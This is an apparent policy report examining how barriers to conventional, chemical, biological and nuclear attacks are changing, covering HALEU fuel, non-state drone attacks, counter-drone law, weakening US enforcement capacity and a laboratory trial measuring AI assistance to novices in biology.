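Many designs for new reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent legally counts as low-enriched, so the security rules for HALEU are lighter than those for the material NNSA removes from old reactors. American demand is growing. In July 2026 the US government promised HALEU for a NASA mission to Mars and for a small reactor for the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). Two months earlier, the government had received 1.7 tonnes from Japan, its largest international shipment of the fuel so far (Salem, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*, 2026).

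In 2024 five scientists, including the weapons designer Richard Garwin, argued in the journal *Science* that some reactors would hold enough HALEU for a crude weapon without further enrichment. They wanted governments to reconsider the 20 per cent enrichment limit. Supporters of the fuel reply that such a weapon would be impractical, and that a government able to build one would choose better material. This reply is less convincing for terrorists, who may have to use whatever they can steal.

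Both sides agree that HALEU is closer to weapons-grade than ordinary reactor fuel, so anyone with an enrichment plant would save time by starting from it. The 20 per cent limit is a convention, and the physics does not change suddenly there. NNSA plans to turn the Venezuelan uranium, which was barely above the limit, into HALEU, which is at or below it. This will change the uranium's legal status much more than its usefulness to a bomb-maker.

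### More enrichment and newer machines

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that enrichment is expanding. New plants in countries that already have nuclear weapons do little to help anyone else get them. Roecker is more concerned about the two dozen or more countries now considering their first nuclear power plant. He wants the world to meet the demand for fuel without spreading enrichment technology, because a country that can enrich uranium for reactors has overcome much of the technical barrier to a weapon.

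Newer enrichment methods might also make a secret plant harder to find. Companies have worked for decades on enriching uranium with lasers, and critics worry that a laser plant could be smaller and use less electricity than a centrifuge plant. But the technique has so far been difficult even for well-funded firms with government support, so it is not an obvious shortcut for a country with less experience.

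Additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, could weaken export controls, which work partly because a government seeking nuclear weapons has to buy specialised parts abroad. If it could print those parts from a digital file, it would have less to buy. But it would still need suitable metals, an advanced printer and people who could tell whether a part was good enough, and export controls cover some of those metals and printers too. For now, 3D printing is more a reason to keep the control lists up to date than evidence that the barrier has fallen.

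### Could a group build a bomb if it had the material?

Specialists have disagreed for decades about how much would still stand in the way of terrorists who obtained fissile material. Roecker, who runs NTI's work on nuclear materials, is among the more worried, and thinks governments pay less attention to the danger than at any time since the Soviet era. He points to violent groups that want to make society collapse, such as the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group that expressed interest in nuclear weapons. He also cites Ethan Melzer, who joined the US Army to further an extremist group's aims and leaked details of a base in Turkey that reportedly houses American nuclear weapons.

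These cases are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of capability, because nobody in them obtained fissile material. Melzer's case shows why staff checks matter, though he was planning an attack on his own unit rather than a theft. Roecker also warns that AI could help a group acquire the necessary knowledge faster, but this would change little for a group without fissile material.

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who listed about 20 hurdles between a group and a nuclear explosion, from finding a corrupt insider to moving the finished weapon unnoticed. If a group had an even chance of clearing each one, its chance of clearing all 20 would be less than one in a million. That result depends heavily on how he divides up the work. With ten hurdles at the same odds, the chance would be about one in a thousand. He also treats the hurdles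 as independent, but a group competent enough to clear the hardest would probably have a better than even chance of clearing the others.

Matthew Bunn of Harvard University reached a very different answer in 2006. His model combined the number of capable groups, how often they might try to get material, and their chances of success at each stage. With figures chosen for illustration, it gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. None has happened in the 20 years since, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, because a constant risk of 29 per cent a decade would still leave about a one in two chance of no attack in 20 years.

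Past attempts don't settle the matter either. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium, and looked for weapons in Russia. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and was probably swindled. Both failed to get material, so neither reached the later steps on which Mueller and Bunn disagree. A group that received material from a friendly government would skip the step that stopped them, and might also get technical help. The government would take a great risk, since investigators might trace the material back to it, and no government is known to have tried this.

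## Does cheaper delivery help every route equally?

Cheap drones help conventional attackers far more than chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A small commercial drone can carry an explosive to its target, which completes the attack. It could also carry a little of a chemical or biological agent, but the attacker would still have to spread the agent effectively. Transporting a nuclear weapon is a minor difficulty compared with getting fissile material. Governments are restricting drone flights and giving police powers to stop them, but so far these measures mostly protect large events planned well in advance.

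### How armed groups took up drones

Manufacturers developed small drones for photographers, farmers and surveyors. As these drones became cheaper and easier to fly, armed groups started buying them too. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. The groups include insurgents, gangs and drug cartels.

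That total counts each group once, whether it has attacked once or a thousand times, so it is a poor measure of the amount of violence. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state actors happen in the Middle East and North Africa. Groups there include Hamas and the Houthis.

Elsewhere the numbers are smaller but rising quickly. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, first tried a drone attack in September 2023, when it dropped two devices on a rival militia and neither exploded. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that the group carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues,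 2026), using ACLED data, puts JNIM's total at 187 by mid-November 2026, so roughly 100 of those attacks must date from 2026.

Colombia's defence ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian. ACLED counted far fewer in Colombia, with 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Counts for Africa also differ. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across the continent in 2025, fewer than ACLED counts for JNIM alone. All of these sources show a steep rise, so the trend is more reliable than any single total.

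Learning to use the drones does not seem to take long. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group allied with JNIM in Mali, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course in 2023. The group first used attack drones about ten months later. (Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.) That is short compared with the years that chemical and biological programmes have needed, but the separatists already had fighters, explosives and a war in which to practise.

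Infobae's *Drones para atacar y rescates multimillonarios para financiarse* (2026) reports that in August 2026 UN monitors judged JNIM's drone capability the most advanced among the al-Qaeda and Islamic State affiliates in the region, but described its attacks as rudimentary. It also cites an estimate that aerial bombing caused about 80 per cent of the 5,980 deaths from air and drone attacks in Africa's jihadist conflicts over the past year. Drones therefore caused at most about a fifth of these deaths, and that fifth may include people killed by army drones.

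### Why explosives gain the most

An explosive does its damage where it goes off, so delivery is complete once a drone has brought it to the target. The operator can also stay at a distance, which lowers the risk of being shot or arrested on the spot.

Cheaper delivery helps an attacker more when the target is well guarded. Armies in the Sahel used to control the air, and their bases were built to stop people arriving by land. Now a weapon costing a few hundred dollars can threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions, as one analyst told Corey-Boulet and colleagues. An attacker who wants to hurt people in an ordinary street gains much less, because he can already walk or drive up to them. A small drone lets an attacker reach more places, but it carries far less than a truck, so it doesn't make the attack more destructive.

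The attacker still needs an explosive and a working drone. In June 2026 the FBI said it had stopped a plot to use explosive drones and snipers against a martial arts event on the White House lawn. *Eight indicted over plan to attack White House UFC fight* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that a grand jury later indicted eight people. The alleged leader had introduced one suspect as the group's manufacturer, but that suspect told officers that he had no explosives and did not know how to build drones. According to *Justice Department charges two more in alleged plot to attack White House* (Lybrand and Rabinowitz, 2026), the complaint against another man quotes him discussing drones and explosives at length but does not allege that he had any.

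A suspect has good reason to understate his abilities, so his statement is weak evidence on its own. But if it is true, this group was still short of both material and skill even though drones were cheap. Police learned of the plot from one suspect's mother rather than from counter-drone equipment. She was worried about his weapons purchases and the people he was talking to online (Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026)).

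### Carrying an agent and spreading it

An explosive only has to be carried to its target, but a chemical or biological agent must also be spread so that people are exposed to a harmful amount while it is still potent. An attacker can carry such an agent to its target perfectly and still harm nobody, because the agent was poor to begin with, lost its strength or never reached people in sufficient amounts.

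Bajema and Zarka list drones among the technologies that could turn digital designs into physical results. But they expect the later stages of developing a biological weapon to remain hard, because living organisms and the environment are unpredictable. For chemical weapons, they write that getting the agent's purity, stability and dispersal right still takes practical expertise and a lot of experimentation.

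The Aum Shinrikyo cult reportedly bought remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s and crashed them while practising. A modern drone largely steadies itself in the air, so the cult would probably avoid that problem today, but the drone would not improve its sarin or anthrax.

Drones are more useful to an actor who has already solved the other problems, such as producing the agent. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping tear gas grenades from drones, which an army with factory-made munitions and trained crews can do fairly easily. No non-state group is known to have caused mass deaths by releasing a chemical or biological agent from a drone. That could change if such groups became much better at producing agents, since drones would remove the obstacle of transport. Drones matter even less for a contagious disease, because infected people do most of the spreading.

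### Nuclear weapons and missiles

Cheaper small drones make almost no difference to nuclear terrorism. A terrorist group without fissile material has no nuclear weapon to deliver. Even if it built a crude device, the device would be much too heavy for hobbyist drones, and the group would probably move it by road or sea.

Delivery is a serious barrier for governments because they need long-range missiles and warheads that fit them. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 11 years after its first nuclear test. Better camera drones do little to speed up that work.

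The main export controls on delivery systems were designed when missiles were the chief worry. Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and later extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 members agree to refuse most exports of the largest missiles and drones. Like the Australia Group, it is an informal arrangement without inspectors. China, Iran and North Korea are not members, though China says it follows the rules.

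These controls have loosened for large military drones. In September 2025 the United States said it would treat their export more like that of crewed aircraft, which makes sales to friendly governments easier. The buyers are states, so the change does little to help terrorists directly, but more countries will own large drones that someone could later steal, capture or pass on.

Small commercial drones mostly fall outside the missile rules. The UN's Resolution 1540 also covers means of delivery, but only missiles and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which excludes a camera drone bought from a shop. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, and since September 2024 it has banned the export of any civilian drone if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for terrorism or military use. Exporters seldom know this when a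 drone changes hands several times before it reaches the Sahara.

Such a common product is hard to control. Nigeria strictly regulates imports of civilian drones, yet in January 2026 jihadists attacked an army base in Borno state with several armed drones. The researcher Malik Samuel told La Nouvelle Tribune that the groups get their drones from smuggling networks that operate across porous borders. The United States is also limiting imports and sales of foreign-made drones, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Its stated concern is the national security risk from foreign producers, and an attacker could still buy a drone from an approved producer.

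### Rules for people who fly drones

Remote identification requires a drone to broadcast an identifying number, its position and, in most systems, the operator's position, so that police can find the person flying it. The United States has enforced the requirement since March 2024. The EU has applied it to most new models since January 2024, and Britain began phasing it in at the start of 2026. It helps police deal quickly with careless hobbyists, which leaves them more time for other operators. It cannot stop a drone, and it is least useful against someone who intends to break the law.

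Governments also close the airspace over likely targets. For the football World Cup in June and July 2026, American authorities imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, hotels, training grounds and fan events, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe* (2026). Operators who ignored them risked criminal charges and fines of up to $100,000. The FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones by 15 July (Police1, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026), and authorities seized more than 700 during the tournament.

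Officials called the operation a success and reported no major security incident. The FBI seized fewer than half of the drones it detected, though some probably flew away before they posed any danger. Most of the pilots were presumably fans or hobbyists who had not read the notices, so we can't infer from the seizure rate how the same teams would do against a determined attacker. The operation was also expensive. The federal government gave the 11 host states and Washington, D.C. $250 million for counter-drone work, according to FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026).

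### Who may stop a drone

Until recently, American police generally could not bring down a suspicious drone legally, because the law treats it as an aircraft. Jamming its signal or taking control of it can also break federal laws on communications and computer misuse. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from several of these laws, but only to protect certain sites. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 widened the departments' powers and gave similar ones to state and local police and to prisons. The detailed rule under the act took effect on 1 July 2026.

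Local officers need an FBI certificate to use these powers. An online course of about 90 minutes qualifies them to detect and track drones and warn the operator. To disable or seize a drone in flight, they must take a two-week residential course in Alabama. By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). An FBI official expects the Alabama centre to train about 150 people a year, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). At that rate, training one officer from each of the roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies would take about 120 years.

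The rule lets larger forces help smaller ones, so not every agency needs its own team. The same official expects most agencies to only detect drones, because a programme that can stop them often costs around $500,000. But an agency that can't stop a drone has to call someone else or try to find the pilot, and an attack may be over before either works.

The procedures also favour events with a known date. Police must normally give the FBI at least 30 days' notice of an operation to stop drones, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Prisons and other permanent sites can get standing approval of their plans for up to a year. An officer with only the detection certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency. A World Cup match therefore gets far more protection than a street market or a protest that forms overnight. There are good reasons for caution,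 since a falling drone can injure people and jamming can disrupt other communications.

Some legal questions are still unsettled. *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* (2026), from the American communications regulator, the FCC, confirms that trained local officers may jam drones under the new law. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, has asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling on jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). The local powers also expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them (FCC, 2026).

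Other countries have gaps too. Reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours in September 2025, and several other European airports that autumn. In many cases investigators never found an operator, and in some they could not confirm that there had been a drone. Armies in the Sahel face actual drone attacks and have much less money. *Lessons from Africa’s Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) recommends layered defences, meaning several systems that back each other up. This is sound advice, but it is expensive for a government with hundreds of scattered outposts, while the attacker needs only a few cheap drones and can choose where to send them.

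### Whether the gap between routes widens

Conventional weapons were already the easiest to obtain and use, and drones have widened that gap by lowering one of the few barriers that still protected guarded targets from them. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the main obstacle usually comes earlier, in making a good agent or getting fissile material, so cheaper delivery changes much less. Drones help organised groups at war the most and make little difference to lone attackers in peaceful countries, who seldom had trouble reaching a target anyway.

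Drones probably also make chemical and biological weapons even less attractive to a group that now has a cheap, tested way to strike an army base. Counter-drone defences apply to every route, because stopping a drone also stops whatever it is carrying. For now, they will mainly help against explosives, since those are what armed groups are putting on drones.

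## Which barriers are changing fastest?

For armed groups at war, the barrier to delivering explosives is falling fastest, because of cheap drones. Over a longer period, the price of synthetic DNA has fallen about a hundredfold. The barrier to obtaining nuclear material rose for decades and has lately levelled off. Nobody has measured a trend for most of the skills involved. The evidence shows that barriers are moving in different directions, but it is too thin to rank them all by speed.

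### Four barriers on four routes

In the table below, a "falling" barrier is getting easier to overcome. Evidence is "firm" if it is a legal text, an official count or a plain physical fact, "fair" if it is a record with known gaps, and "weak" if it is a forecast, an expert opinion or a handful of cases. Both the directions and the evidence ratings are judgements.

| Barrier | Conventional | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear |
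|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Rising in EU shops, in one step in 2021. The EU bars unlicensed private buyers from restricted precursors. Firm on the law, not on its effect. | Rising slowly for warfare agents, probably falling for US industrial chemicals. OPCW members had destroyed 72,304 declared tonnes by July 2023. Firm for declared stocks. | Falling, fast until the late 2010s. The price of a gene fell from about $10 to under 10 cents per base. Fair: list prices only. | Rose slowly, now level. Countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2020. Firm on the count. |
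| Equipment | Falling slowly for home-made guns. The European Commission expects 3D printing to add to supply. Weak: a forecast. | Falling slowly. China, the largest chemical producer, is outside the Australia Group. Weak: no sales or price series. | Falling, speed unknown. In 2026 an AI system tested over 36,000 mixtures through an automated laboratory. Fair: no count of such services. | Level, perhaps starting to fall. Laser enrichment is still difficult for well-funded firms. Weak: secret plants may go unseen. |
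| Skill | Roughly level. Europol finds that many attackers lack experience. Weak: no series. | No clear trend. Islamic State's mustard agent was weaker than that of First World War armies. Weak: one group. | Falling for basic laboratory work, disputed for weapons. iGEM grew from five teams in 2004 to about 400. Weak: students with supervisors. | Level. Young physicists produced a credible design from public sources in the 1960s. Fair: design only. |
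| Delivery | Falling fast for armed groups. JNIM's drone strikes rose from under 10 in 2024 to about 80 in 2025. Fair: totals differ between sources. | Falling slightly for transport, level for spreading. No non-state group is known to have caused mass deaths with a drone-borne agent. Weak: an absence of cases. | Roughly level. Bajema and Zarka expect the later stages to stay hard. Weak: expert opinion. | Level for terrorist groups. A crude device would be much too heavy for a hobby drone. Firm. |

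Eight of the sixteen cells rest on weak evidence. Every cell in the material row is supported by a law, a stock figure or a price list, because governments and companies keep such records for their own purposes. No one keeps similar records of skill. The one cell in the skill row with better evidence covers only the design of a nuclear weapon on paper, which was never what kept a group from getting one.

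Some cells also combine opposite trends. Preparing to make explosives at home became harder in Europe, while American rules for shops barely changed. The United States stopped enforcing security rules at chemical sites in the same month that it finished destroying its chemical weapons. A worldwide average would show almost no change in either cell, which would be wrong.

### Why the speeds have no common unit

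JNIM carried out about eight times as many drone strikes in 2025 as in 2024. The price of synthetic DNA fell by 99 per cent in a little under twenty years, or by half roughly every three years. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell by ten in eight years. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be ranked.

A count of strikes measures how often a group attacked, which depends on the course of a war as well as on the price of drones. A price list shows only what a lawful customer pays. A country with a few kilograms of material adds as much to the count of countries as one with hundreds of tonnes. Laws have no natural unit of measurement, so analysts can date a ban but can't say how much it raised the barrier. Seizures and incident reports are the hardest to interpret, since they go up when smuggling increases and also when officials look harder or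 file late, as happened with the IAEA's figures for 2025.

A large percentage fall in the price of one item can make little difference to the cost of a whole project. If an item that made up one per cent of the cost becomes 90 per cent cheaper, the project gets less than one per cent cheaper. To know whether a fall matters, an analyst needs the rest of the budget, which is usually unknown for a secret weapons project.

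A better comparison would directly estimate the money, time and people needed to overcome each barrier, and the odds of being detected. An analyst would choose one type of actor and one goal, then compare all four measures between, say, 2016 and 2026. This would still give four separate rates of change for each barrier. There is no standard way to convert a risk of prison into dollars, and a group that expects to die in the attack would weigh that risk differently from one that doesn't.

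The data for these measures are uneven:

- **Money.** Prices exist for DNA, laboratory services and commercial drones, but not for secrecy or bribes.
- **Time.** There are good case histories, such as those of the Soviet anthrax plant and the Malian separatists' drones. They cover different routes at different dates, so they give no rate of change for either.
- **People.** START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, includes a database of individuals with details of their education and background. Researchers could use it to ask whether the people who attempt such attacks now have less training than those who tried in the 1990s.
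- **Odds of detection.** Police know how many plots they stopped and how many attacks went ahead. They don't know how many people gave up unnoticed or are still preparing, so any detection rate leaves out part of the total.

The four measures also affect each other. Suppose a project involves ten separate purchases or conversations, each with a 10 per cent chance of alerting someone. If the chances are independent, the project has about a 35 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If a new machine halves the number of steps, that chance rises to 59 per cent, even if the police are just as watchful. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a change in equipment can matter even to an actor with plenty of money. A licence requirement has the opposite effect because it adds a step.

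### Technology stays, while laws can lapse

Technology and written knowledge tend to lower barriers more often than they raise them. A government can't withdraw a published method from everyone who has read it, machines already sold keep working, and manufacturers seldom return to a more expensive process. Tacit knowledge is an exception, because it can disappear with the people who have it.

Laws can raise or lower barriers, sometimes quickly. Japan passed a specific law against making sarin within weeks of the Tokyo subway attack, and China's latest export controls on drug precursors took effect the day it announced them. But most controls take much longer. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took another four years to enter into force. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International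 Peace Research Institute argues that slow diplomacy and national implementation are poorly matched to fast, decentralised innovation.

Removing a control can take far less effort than building one. The American security rules for chemical sites date from 2007, and GAO reports that adding checks against the terrorist watchlist took until 2015. The rules lapsed in 2023, although both parties supported them and the industry they regulated was worried about losing them (Axios, 2023). Because the law had an expiry date, one senator's objection was enough to block its renewal.

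DNA screening has taken even longer to build, and the work was interrupted when a new president ordered a rewrite. The current American rules will apply in full 17 years after the first voluntary guidance.

Restoring a lapsed control is harder than renewing it on time. CISA told GAO that it can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk chemical sites. Companies complained that their long-standing contacts at the agency had left. If Congress revived the rules, officials would have to find the sites, hire inspectors and review security plans again to restore the earlier level of protection.

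These cases may make laws look more fragile than they are, because a lapse gets more attention than a routine renewal. American rules on dangerous pathogens have lasted since 1996. Any member can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, but none has. Laws with an expiry date are more vulnerable because they lapse if legislators do nothing. The EU's precursor regulation has no expiry date, so legislators would have to repeal it to end it.

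Physically removing weapons or material lasts longer than a law or a promise. A government that has destroyed its munitions or sent its enriched uranium abroad would have to make or acquire replacements, whereas it could repeal a law with a vote. This is a good reason to give the destruction of chemical stockpiles and the removal of enriched uranium from research reactors more weight than a new licensing rule that seems equally strict.

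### Borders and the weakest rule within reach

National laws also apply only within a country's borders. For an actor who can buy abroad, the barrier is roughly the difficulty of getting an item in a country plus the difficulty of bringing it home, for whichever country within reach has the lowest total. Suppose the difficulty is 10 at home, and 4 abroad plus 3 for smuggling the item in, so the barrier is 7. Better border checks or a stricter rule in the other country would raise it immediately, but doubling the difficulty at home would not.

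The Netherlands' ban on heavy fireworks has not cut off supplies from elsewhere in Europe, and Nigeria's strict import rules have not stopped smugglers of armed drones. Synthetic DNA may be a similar case, because the American policy does not cover suppliers that serve only foreign markets.

National controls hinder isolated novices more than organised groups, because novices have fewer suppliers within reach. A trafficking network can buy wherever on a continent the rules are weakest, but a lone teenager with no contacts may be limited to local shops and websites that deliver to his address. Customs officers also have a chance to notice anything brought across a border.

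Common minimum standards are the obvious remedy, but they are the slowest kind of control to adopt. The EU can sometimes avoid this delay because a regulation binds all its members at once. No comparable body can bind every country, although the UN Security Council came close with Resolution 1540.

### Fewer people to enforce the rules

Rules raise a barrier only if somebody enforces them, and the same police officers, prosecutors and analysts often work on several routes. A change in their numbers can affect the odds of detection for every kind of weapon at once. Arnold and Mauroni argue that the United States is losing this enforcement capacity. Other sources support much of their list of losses, but also show that the government moved some of the work elsewhere.

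The best-documented case is the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which helped states and cities prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It nearly closed in 2023, when its legal authority was due to expire and hundreds of employees faced losing their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023). The office survived that deadline, but the next administration proposed dismantling it and Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

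Much of the office's work continues under other managers. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that radiation detectors went to the border agency and training to the emergency management agency, and he thinks both moves make sense. The transfers include $38 million for buying radiation detection systems, according to a budget summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But a civil service coordinator now does the job an assistant secretary used to do, so Coyle expects the subject to carry much less weight in the department.

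The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence on these weapons, also closed in 2025. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* described the plan as dissolving the centre. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called the centre redundant in its *Fact Sheet*, because another part of the office already followed the same subject, and estimated that the change would save about $29 million a year. The centre's core functions were to move into two other units. Redundancy is a fair argument if those units kept the specialists, but the fact sheet doesn't show how many stayed.

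The evidence on the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate is less direct. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, cites a trade magazine's account that the bureau folded the directorate into its Counterterrorism Division. It also notes that the directorate is missing from the FBI's April 2026 organisation chart. The report is openly hostile to the administration, but anyone can check the chart. The chart doesn't show whether the directorate's experts still do the same work in another division.

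Arnold and Mauroni also list smaller losses at military institutions, including an Air Force research centre that closed in 2025 and a National Defense University centre that was downsized. Their own account is the main evidence for these losses. The decline they describe began under earlier administrations, and the present one has sped it up. Congress ended an annual report on counter-proliferation programmes in 2013, and a yearly conference where policy officials met technical specialists lost momentum after 2018 and stopped after 2023.

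Staff numbers give a rough idea of the scale. By GAO's count, CISA's remaining chemical security staff filled only a quarter of the 207 authorised posts in the 2025 financial year. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports that the department's 2026 budget proposal linked a cut of $40 million and 178 posts to the end of the chemical site rules and delays to another chemical programme. For conventional weapons, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee staff report that the federal firearms and explosives bureau lost 14 per cent of its workforce in a year. An alumni network cited in Fortune (2026) estimates that about half of the counterterrorism prosecutors in the Justice Department's national security division have left since January 2025.

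These figures measure the government's inputs, and nobody has published a matching measure of what it detects. A smaller office may drop its least useful work first. The Justice Department told Fortune in March 2026 that there were no known or credible threats to the homeland, though that assurance depends on the remaining staff's ability to find one. Reassigned staff can also move back. In May 2025 the FBI ordered its agents to put immigration cases first, then returned some of them to counterterrorism in June after the American strikes on Iran. Hiring and training replacements for experts who have resigned takes much longer.

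Enforcement is growing against at least one threat, drones, which American police now have the powers and some of the money to stop. The United States may so be adding capacity against the threat it sees most often while losing capacity against rarer ones. That could be a sensible use of limited staff, or it could leave nobody who recognises an unusual case. It is hard to tell which without a record of detections.

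### The missing record of attempts

The best public record of attempts with unconventional weapons has also lost government funding, according to Arnold and Mauroni. The record, kept by START at the University of Maryland, lists 593 events involving violent non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, with up to 106 details on each. The university calls its databases the largest public ones of their kind and names a Defense Department research office as sponsor. Neither Maryland source confirms the loss of funding, but the 2024 end date of the published data is consistent with it.

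The Department of Homeland Security later ended $3 million in support for a separate Maryland database on domestic terrorism, hate crimes and school shootings, and the database then disappeared from the consortium's website, according to Crime and Justice News' *DHS Ends Funding For Database Tracking Domestic Terrorism*. Together, the two cuts leave researchers with less information on both conventional and unconventional attacks.

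Even with a fully funded database, researchers would need several years of data to distinguish a moderate rise from noise. The 593 events average about 17 a year worldwide, across several kinds of weapon. If events occur independently, chance alone would often move the annual total up or down by four or more. A gap starting in 2024 also falls just when general-purpose AI systems were improving quickly. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that private companies worried about these risks could pay for the work. It would be cheap by AI industry standards, but researchers would need to stay independent of sponsors with an interest in the findings.

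### Which contrasts survive the weak data

Barriers are eroding unevenly, even without the eight cells with weak evidence. Drone delivery is getting easier for armed groups and DNA has become much cheaper, but weapons-usable nuclear material is in fewer countries than in 2012 and the declared chemical stockpiles are gone. No plausible correction to the figures would make all these trends go in the same direction.

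The contrast between conventional delivery and nuclear material is the best supported. Estimates of the number of drone attacks vary widely, but all show a steep rise, while the number of countries holding nuclear material has not increased. European and American legal controls on chemicals also clearly differ, but the data can't yet show whether that difference has affected attackers.

In biology, access to materials has probably improved faster than access to skills. DNA prices have fallen a lot, and the fall is well documented, while nobody has shown a comparable change in what beginners can do in the lab. But beginners' abilities may have changed without anyone measuring it, so this contrast is less certain.

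Claims about whole routes have the weakest support. There is no sound basis for saying that biological weapons are getting easier to make faster than chemical ones, because the comparison depends on skill and equipment, where the evidence for both routes is mostly weak. An overall ranking of the four routes has no sound basis either, because it would have to combine prices, laws and a few failed plots into one score, and the order would depend mainly on the weights its author chose.

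## What has AI been shown to add on each route?

AI systems help people answer scientific questions and solve problems on a computer. There is much less evidence that they help anyone make a weapon, and most of it concerns biology. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than beginners with only the internet, though those with AI tended to get further. There are few public tests of whether AI helps with chemical or nuclear weapons, and most assess only written answers. Attackers are known to have used chatbots for help with explosives, but nobody has measured whether this made them more capable.

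In the table below, a dash marks a route with little or no public evidence of that kind.

| Type of evidence | Conventional | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with beginners | – | – | Yes | – |
| Attack plans written with and without AI | – | Yes | Yes | Smuggling only |
| Developers' published ratings | – | Yes, often combined with biology | Yes | Few |
| Expert survey | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
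| Experiments with design tools | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recorded use by attackers | Yes | – | – | – |

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop some dangerous answers.

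Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks. Three of these formed a core series that modelled the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

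Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group. That gap was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

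Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They estimated the chance that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent.

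The range is wide because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence, so AI could have had a fairly large effect on completion without the trial detecting it.

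AI looks more useful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks, and on 21 of those steps the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group. AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going. It is unknown whether more of them would have finished with another few months.

The participants' experience suggests why the gains were modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from text. AI users asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and supplies. By the last week, AI users thought AI was less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet group, which couldn't use AI, had become more convinced that it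 would have helped.

### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

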